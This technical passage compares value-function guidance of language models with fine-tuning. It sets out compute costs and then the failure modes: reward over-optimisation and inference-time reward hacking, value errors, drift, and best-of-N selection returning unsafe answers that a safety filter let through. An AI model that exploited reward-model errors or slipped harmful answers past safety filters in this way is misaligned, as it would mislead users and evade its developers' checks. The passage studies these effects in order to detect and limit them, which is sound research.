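That work is substantial. A training pass takes about six operations per weight for each token, compared with two for generation, but an 8-billion-weight model generates the answers and a 1-billion-weight network learns from them. Generating an answer therefore takes nearly three times as much work as one pass of value training on it. The next table estimates the work for one prompt in billions of operations, per token of answer length:

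| Step | One-round methods | Iterative Value Refinement | DPO with freshly sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing answers with the base model | 16 | 128 | 32 |
| Scoring them with a 1B reward model | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Guidance in round two | – | 40 | – |
| Running DPO's frozen reference model | – | – | 32 |
| One training pass | 6 | 48 | 96 |
| Total | 24 | 232 | 164 |

On this count, Iterative Value Refinement takes about 1.4 times as much computation as DPO, rather than half as much. This rough estimate ignores the prompts, which add more computation to training than to generation. If each prompt is twice as long as its answer, the two methods need about the same amount. Both counts also depend on how many prompts each method needs and how many times it passes over the data. Liu and colleagues trained their value function for two passes.

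The training times reported by Rashid and colleagues don't show an advantage for guidance either. For summaries, FaRMA's network took 70 minutes to train on four A40 GPUs, or 280 GPU-minutes, while DPO took 150 minutes on one. DPO trained only low-rank adapters, which partly explains the difference. PPO took 106 minutes on a single A100, a faster GPU, but it also needed a reward model.

Guidance has a clearer advantage in memory. A common training setup uses about 16 bytes per weight to store the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's records. That comes to 112 GB for a 7-billion-weight value function and 1,120 GB for a 70-billion-weight base model. Zhang and colleagues trained their 7-billion-weight value functions on eight GPUs with 320 GB in total, which is not enough to update every weight of the 70-billion-weight model they guided. Low-rank adapters reduce the memory needed, but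 the GPUs still have to hold the large model during training.

### When fine-tuning pays for itself

If guidance costs less to train, fine-tuning makes up the difference by saving work on each answer. The break-even number of answers is

n = (training cost of fine-tuning − training cost of guidance) / (cost of a guided answer − cost of a fine-tuned answer).

In timings by Rashid and colleagues, a summary took 17.4 seconds with controlled decoding and 1.2 seconds with the PPO model, so fine-tuning saved 16.2 seconds per summary. PPO took 106 minutes, or 6,360 seconds, to train. Even if training the value function had taken no time, PPO would have used less total time than controlled decoding after about 390 summaries. Against FaRMA, which took 3 seconds per summary, the break-even point is about 3,500 summaries. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the GPUs were not all of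 the same type and the times are rounded.

With an 8-billion-weight base model, and a value function and a reward model of 1 billion weights each, a guided search with 16 candidates takes as much compute as 20 unguided answers. DPO takes about as much as 10 unguided answers for each training prompt. DPO on 10,000 prompts would therefore use less total compute than guided search after about 5,400 answers, a number that a busy service would reach quickly.

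This comparison assumes the two answers are equally good. A developer who needs the quality of a search could also run best-of-16 on the fine-tuned model, which would remove most of the difference in cost per answer. For a service with many users and one fixed reward, cost alone usually favours fine-tuning. Guidance makes more sense for experiments, for tasks with few requests, and in two other situations.

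One is a lack of access to the weights. Han and colleagues used OpenAI's API to improve GPT-3.5 on a task of searching for homes with a software tool. They collected 8,000 queries with GPT-3.5's responses, trained a value function with 1 billion weights on whether each response succeeded, and used it to choose among the five most likely tokens at each step. With one worked example in the prompt, the success rate rose from 62.8% to 84.5%. This kind of guidance can need a separate API request for every token, and a provider that charges for input text may charge for the prompt each time. Search over chunks needs fewer requests. If the API can return several continuations at once, the 53-token summary takes 13 requests, one for the 16 openings and four for each of the three later chunks.

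A model can sometimes be fine-tuned even when its weights are private. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service, for example, trains a model on a customer's data without giving the customer the weights. Zhang and colleagues present their method as a substitute for this service and call the two equivalent, but their experiments compare the method with DPO, not with reinforcement fine-tuning. Where a provider offers such a service, the choice again depends on the price of training and the number of answers.

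The other situation is a service whose users want different things. A developer who relies on fine-tuning must train a separate model for each balance of rewards, whereas guidance can combine a few stored value functions as needed. Guidance can also vary the strength of a single preference. Han and colleagues trained one value function to favour shorter answers and another to favour formal language. Increasing the weight on the first steadily reduced the average number of words, and stronger guidance from the second turned a joking explanation of data compression into a technical one.

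It can be hard to balance several rewards in a single fine-tuned model. When Han and colleagues used PPO to train one model for three qualities of a summary, it favoured different qualities at different points in training. The balance was reasonable partway through, but by the end the model's performance on one quality had collapsed. Low-rank adapters reduce the storage needed for many fine-tuned versions, so the case for guidance is strongest when users can choose any combination of preferences rather than a few standard ones.

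### Training the base model on guided answers

A developer with access to the weights can use guidance first and fine-tune later. Once the guided answers are good enough, the developer trains the base model to imitate them, much as maximum a posteriori policy optimisation trains its policy network to imitate a reweighted policy. The fine-tuned model then answers with one sample and no value functions.

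In the example with 16 candidates, generating 10,000 guided answers takes as much compute as 200,000 unguided ones, and training on them once adds the equivalent of 30,000 more. The new model saves that much compute after about 12,000 answers. If the service has already stored guided answers that its users allow it to reuse, only the training is extra, and the new model saves that compute after about 1,600 answers.

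Imitation fixes one reward and one strength of guidance in the weights, so it suits a preference that all users share. The new model may also be less accurate than the guided model it imitates, so the developer should compare the two on new prompts before removing the value functions. If further improvement is worthwhile, the new model can serve as the base model for another series of rounds. Under the accumulating rule, this also removes the need to store all the earlier value functions, because the new weights approximate their combined effect.

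## Recognising the ways it goes wrong

Guidance relies on a reward model, a value function and a base model, and any of them can cause poor results. Comparing the guiding reward, which comes from the reward model that labelled the training answers, with an independent judge's score helps a developer find the cause. If the guiding reward rises from round to round while the judge's score stalls, the reward model is the likely cause. If the guiding reward falls, the problem is in the value function or in how the program uses it.

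### Over-optimisation

Suppose a base model writes three kinds of answer to a prompt. Poor answers have a probability of 0.69, and their reward and true quality are both 0. Good answers have a probability of 0.30, and both numbers are 2. The remaining 0.01 goes to answers that sound authoritative but are wrong. Their true quality is 0, but the reward model gives them 4. With exact values and β = 1, the accumulating rule produces these results:

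| Rounds | Guiding reward | True quality | Probability of an authoritative wrong answer | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 3.86 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 4.11 |

The guiding reward improves in every round, but true quality peaks after the first. Each value function learns from the same reward model, so adding them up cancels some of their separate training errors but reinforces the mistake they all inherit from that model. Online RLHF can correct such mistakes by collecting new human preferences on the latest policy's answers. Liu and colleagues present skipping that step as a saving, but it also means their reward model is never trained on the answers that guidance produces.

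Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described this pattern for language models in 2022, using a fixed reward model in place of human judges. When they optimised against an imperfect imitation of that model, the score from the fixed model first rose and then fell, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports the same pattern in best-of-N. A reward model chose among up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers.

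*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) attributes the decline to the winner's curse. Just as the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated the item's value, the highest-scoring answer is often one that the reward model overrates. The paper defines the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which true quality falls while the guiding reward and the KL divergence keep rising. A peak is not certain, because the analysis allows four patterns: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and steady decline.

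True quality can fall and then recover as the optimisation gets stronger. A theorem in Khalaf and colleagues' June 2025 preprint allows at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose an answer outscores a share u of base-model answers and has true quality u − 0.6u¹⁰ + 0.2u¹⁰⁰. The average quality of best-of-N then rises to 0.64 at N = 6, falls to 0.54 at about N = 75 and climbs back towards 0.60. A developer should therefore test a range of settings instead of stopping at the first decline. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the best setting using answers that have both a guiding reward and a true score. In policy iteration, the settings to vary are β, the number of rounds and the number of candidates.

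Another remedy is to lower the scores of unusual answers, where the reward model is least reliable. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary base-model answers. The network predicts poorly on text unlike its training data, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward. They trained the network only on GSM8K questions and tested it on GSM8K and two other sets. Each cell gives the best accuracy reached with any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512.

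| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevents most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, choosing the most ordinary answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests that this reward model did more harm than good there. A developer could also subtract the penalty before training a value function, although Yu and colleagues tested it only for choosing among whole answers. In later rounds, a penalty trained on base-model answers would penalise good changes as well as bad ones, because guided answers are meant to differ from the base model's. If it were retrained on guided answers, it would no longer penalise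 flaws that had already become common.

### Best-of-Tails

The exponential in the reweighting formula helps rare, overrated answers gain most of the probability, and a KL penalty does little to prevent this. Raising an answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 gives a KL divergence of 1.6 nats, and raising it from 0.0001 to 0.5 gives only 3.9 nats, although the answer was a hundred times rarer. The χ² divergence, which sums the squared new probabilities divided by the old ones and subtracts 1, is about 24 in the first case and 2,499 in the second. If a developer penalises χ² instead of KL, the best weights grow in proportion to the reward rather than exponentially. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes this more cautious rule. Yu and colleagues object that it also holds back good answers that are merely unusual.

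Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between the two rules separately for each prompt. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and give an answer with reward r the weight

[ 1 + (α − 1) · r/β ]^(1/(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1, this becomes exp(r/β), and at α = 2 it is linear. To set α, the program samples N answers and takes the top K rewards, where K is about √N. It then computes κ, the average of log((1 − r₍K+1₎)/(1 − rᵢ)) over those K rewards, where rᵢ is the i-th highest reward. κ is large when rewards cluster near the maximum. The program sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant.

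For example, take 16 answers per prompt, with κ₀ = 0.1 (a value Hsu and colleagues use in one experiment) and β = 0.1. If one prompt's five highest rewards are 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.90, κ is 1.33 and α is 1.93, and an answer scoring 1 has 1.9 times the weight of an answer scoring 0.5. If another prompt's five highest are 0.62, 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59, κ is 0.04 and α is 1.30, and the ratio is nearly 5. The exponential rule gives a ratio of 148 for both prompts.

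The method thus reweights answers weakly when many score close to the maximum and strongly when high scores are rare. Hsu and colleagues derive this from upper bounds on the quality lost. When high scores are common, strong reweighting adds little reward and amplifies the reward model's errors, but it is needed to pick out high-scoring answers when they are rare.

Hsu and colleagues tested three base models with 2 to 7 billion weights and four reward models on mathematics and science questions, with up to 1,024 answers per question. Accuracy under best-of-N typically rose and then fell, while the linear rule levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the linear rule without the later decline. Using it in guided search calls for caution because they warn that κ is noisy with fewer than 50 samples, and the searches described earlier have 16 candidates. The calculation also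 uses only the reward model's scores, so it provides no check on whether the high ones are deserved.

### Value errors on unfamiliar text

A value function can mislead the search even when the reward model is perfect. Guidance leads to prefixes that were rare or absent in the training data, where predictions are least accurate, and choosing the highest prediction favours overestimates. If 16 candidate chunks are equally good and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's predicted value will be about 1.8 too high on average. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the winner will appear 2.5 points better than the average candidate, but half of that lead will be prediction error.

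A developer can check whether the search is selecting overestimates by saving the value function's predictions during guided generation and comparing them with the final rewards. Because the value function was trained on the previous policy's answers, it should, if anything, underestimate how well the improved policy will finish a prefix. If the predictions are higher than the rewards on average, the search is selecting overestimates. The comparison should use the guiding reward, so that flaws in the reward model don't affect it.

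Falling rewards are another sign. In the summarisation experiment by Liu and colleagues, the rewards of both one-round value methods and of ARGS dropped once the KL divergence exceeded 0.4. The scores apparently came from the same reward model that guided the methods, so over-optimisation can't explain the drop. It could come from prediction errors or from accurate values that describe the wrong policy. In the earlier tree, exact base-model values raise the average reward less with β = 0.1 than with β = 1. But exact values can't push the average reward below the base model's, so a guided policy that does worse than the base model must have value errors or a faulty selection rule.

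Another round corrects overestimates because guidance produces more of the text that the value function overrates. The reward model scores the finished answers, and the next value function learns that they are worse than predicted. Underestimates don't correct themselves in this way, because guidance produces less of the underrated text. Suppose an opening has a probability of 0.1 under the base model, and the first value function rates it 3 points below equally good alternatives. The opening would appear about 1,000 times in 10,000 base-model answers, but only about 55 times in 10,000 guided answers with β = 1, and about three times with β = 0.5. The next value function then has little evidence that the opening is as good as the alternatives. Letting the base model write some of the openings, as described earlier, keeps such text in the training data.

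The accumulating rule also corrects overestimates slowly, because it keeps the value function that made them. Suppose a chunk is really 2 points worse than its rival, but the first value function scores it 5 points too high, so it appears 3 points better. Later value functions score it correctly. With equal weights, its lead falls from 3 to 1 in the second round and to −1 in the third. With the weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4 that Zhang and colleagues used for instruction following, it still leads by 1.2 after three rounds. The replacing rule would reject the chunk in the second round.

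Small errors can also compound over a long answer. If errors make each of 100 tokens in an answer 5% too likely, the whole answer becomes about 130 times too likely. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that seemingly harmless errors in a learned scorer can cause standard decoding methods to fail badly. Its proposed algorithm, VGB, sometimes goes back to a shorter prefix and tries another continuation. The base model and the scorer together determine how likely each move is. The paper proves that this makes generation more robust to scoring errors, but going back requires generating some text more than once.

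### Answers the base model almost never writes

A search can select only what the base model proposes. Suppose the correct next word has a base-model probability of one in a million. Sixteen proposals will include it about once in 62,500 attempts. Even if the program scored every possible token, the word's value would have to exceed the alternatives' by 13.8β for it to have a 50% chance of being chosen. A value function trained on base-model answers is unlikely to have learned to value the word that highly, because it hardly ever appears in them. More rounds of policy iteration don't help if no policy ever writes the word.

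The search can find an answer that is just as rare overall if each of its chunks is more common, because it keeps partial successes, as the earlier comparison showed. Its success depends on the probability of the least likely chunk.

The developer needs a task with checkable answers to recognise this failure. If the program rejects a correct candidate, the reward model or the value function has failed. If none of the candidates is correct, the base model is too weak or the program sampled too few candidates. If 1,000 independent samples contain no correct answer, the developer can be 95% confident that the base model's success rate is below 0.3%.

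Hsu and colleagues express the limit as coverage, the average of π\*(y)/π₀(y) over answers y from the best policy π\*. If π\* always gives one answer and the base model π₀ gives it with probability p, coverage is 1/p. Their bound on lost quality grows with the square root of coverage minus 1, so when p is one in a million, this factor is about 1,000.

Changing the weights can overcome the limit. Supervised fine-tuning can raise the probability of an answer written by a person or a stronger model, even if the base model would never have produced it. Reinforcement learning usually starts from the model's own samples, so it can face the same shortage of good answers at first. But the new weights can make an answer more likely on prompts where the model never sampled it, whereas a value function can only act on answers the model proposes. Hsu and colleagues also list putting examples in the prompt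 as a remedy, which doesn't change the weights. If a document or worked example makes the model likely enough to propose the missing answer, guidance can then select it.

### Drift from the base model

In the three-round table above, the KL divergence from the base model rises from 0.68 to 4.11 nats, although β never changes. Under the accumulating rule, a small change in each round doesn't guarantee a small change overall, so the developer has to measure the total.

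With token-by-token guidance, the program has both the base model's probabilities and the reweighted ones at each step, so it can calculate the divergence for each token. It adds these figures over the whole answer and averages the totals over many guided answers. The developer should also look at the prompts with the highest totals, because a moderate average can hide a few very unusual answers.

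Beam search over chunks doesn't give a probability for the answer it returns, so the program can't calculate the divergence this way. It can still record each guided answer's per-token probability under the base model and compare this with the base model's own answers. A sharp fall means the text has become unusual. A sharp rise can also be a warning, because language models often assign high probability to repeated text, such as the row of full stops in one of Zhang and colleagues' summaries.

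Taking smaller steps in later rounds slows the drift. In the three-answer example, raising β from 1 to 2 to 2.5 over three rounds reduces the final divergence from 4.11 to 2.42 nats and increases true quality from 0.14 to 0.79. More rounds would still increase the divergence. With a fixed reference, as in the method of Carleton and colleagues, the policy in this example would stay at its round-one divergence of 0.68 nats and true quality of 1.28, though with longer answers the divergence can still change between rounds.

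Even if you stop at a preset KL limit, as suggested earlier, you still need an independent judge. After one round, when the KL divergence is only 0.68 nats, the authoritative wrong answers are already 16 times as common as in the base model.

### Helpfulness at the expense of safety

A reward for helpfulness may favour a detailed answer to a dangerous request over a refusal. Developers can recognise this problem when the harm score rises along with the helpfulness score. They often subtract a penalty for harm and adjust its size by hand. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the penalty's size from a safety limit.

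They train a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm. The objective is the same as in RLHF, but now the average cost must not exceed a limit τ. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the limit into a price λ per unit of cost, so the program scores each answer by

r(y) − λ · c(y).

Suppose one answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. The program ranks the first answer higher when λ is below one third and the second higher when λ is above one third.

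For any λ, the best policy is the RLHF optimum for this combined score, and raising λ can never raise that policy's average cost. A program can therefore find the right λ by repeatedly halving a range of possible values. It tries a higher λ if the average cost is above the limit and a lower one otherwise. Chittepu and colleagues sample 20 base-model answers to each of 2,000 prompts and estimate the cost at each λ by reweighting these answers, so the search doesn't need to generate new text. They repeat the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data and, to be safe, use a λ near the top of the results.

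They tested different limits with best-of-20 and a 3-billion-weight Llama model. Lower costs are safer.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

The method met every achievable limit, though it was slightly stricter than necessary. At a limit of −3.50, for example, it chose a small penalty even though the average cost was already −3.503 with no penalty (λ = 0). The last two rows again show the base model's limitations. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 requires a penalty ten times as large, and no penalty achieves −5.00 because the base model's answers aren't safe enough.

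Chittepu and colleagues used separate reward and cost models to compare methods on 1,024 test prompts. Best-of-20 with the calculated λ had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the weights frozen. Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes the model under the same kind of limit, did better still. GPT-4o-mini also ranked Safe RLHF first, but its scores for best-of-20 barely changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's scores mostly reflect overall quality, since its helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. This is plausible, but the evidence that choosing λ carefully helps still comes from only one pair of reward and cost models.

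The calculation is exact only for the best policy over whole answers. Chittepu and colleagues call it a heuristic for token-by-token guidance. They tested three token-level methods, and the separate reward model scored the answers from all three as less helpful than the unguided model's. Controlled decoding did best of the three, which they attribute to its trained value function.

In policy iteration, a developer could train one value function for reward and another for cost, and guide the model with the reward value minus λ times the cost value. Each round changes the policy and therefore its average cost, so the developer would need to measure the cost on new guided answers and adjust λ. The limit on cost applies only to the average, so a few very harmful answers can go unnoticed among many safe ones, and the developer should check the worst cases separately.

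### Testing the guided system

Safety test results for the base model don't apply to the guided system, even though the weights are identical. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show this in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They sampled a fixed set of 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. A safety filter removed the answers it classified as unsafe, a reward model selected from the rest, and a separate classifier evaluated the selected answer.

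With one candidate, the reward model had no choice to make, and 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe. With 256 candidates, the figure rose to 13.4% under one reward model and fell to 6.8% under another, although the base model, the answers and the filter were the same. Only 1.6% of the selections were unsafe because no safe answer had passed the filter. In the other unsafe selections, an unsafe answer outscored every safe one.

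A very accurate filter can still fail in this way. If 1% of a model's answers are unsafe but pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer, best-of-100 returns one of them at least 63% of the time, and best-of-500 at least 99%. Wachi and colleagues also tested a more cautious selection rule, based on the χ² divergence, which limits how much the reward model can amplify the filter's mistakes but can't remove them. With the better reward model, this rule returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, more often than taking the highest-scoring answer did.

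Their theory covers independent whole answers. They suggest that methods which steer generation repeatedly may amplify a filter's errors more, but they did not test this. Guidance can make a model safer than tests of the model alone suggest, as in the jailbreak experiments described earlier. Developers therefore need to test the complete system with the value functions, β, number of candidates and filter that users will get, and repeat the tests after every round. The tests should include harmless requests to catch unnecessary refusals.
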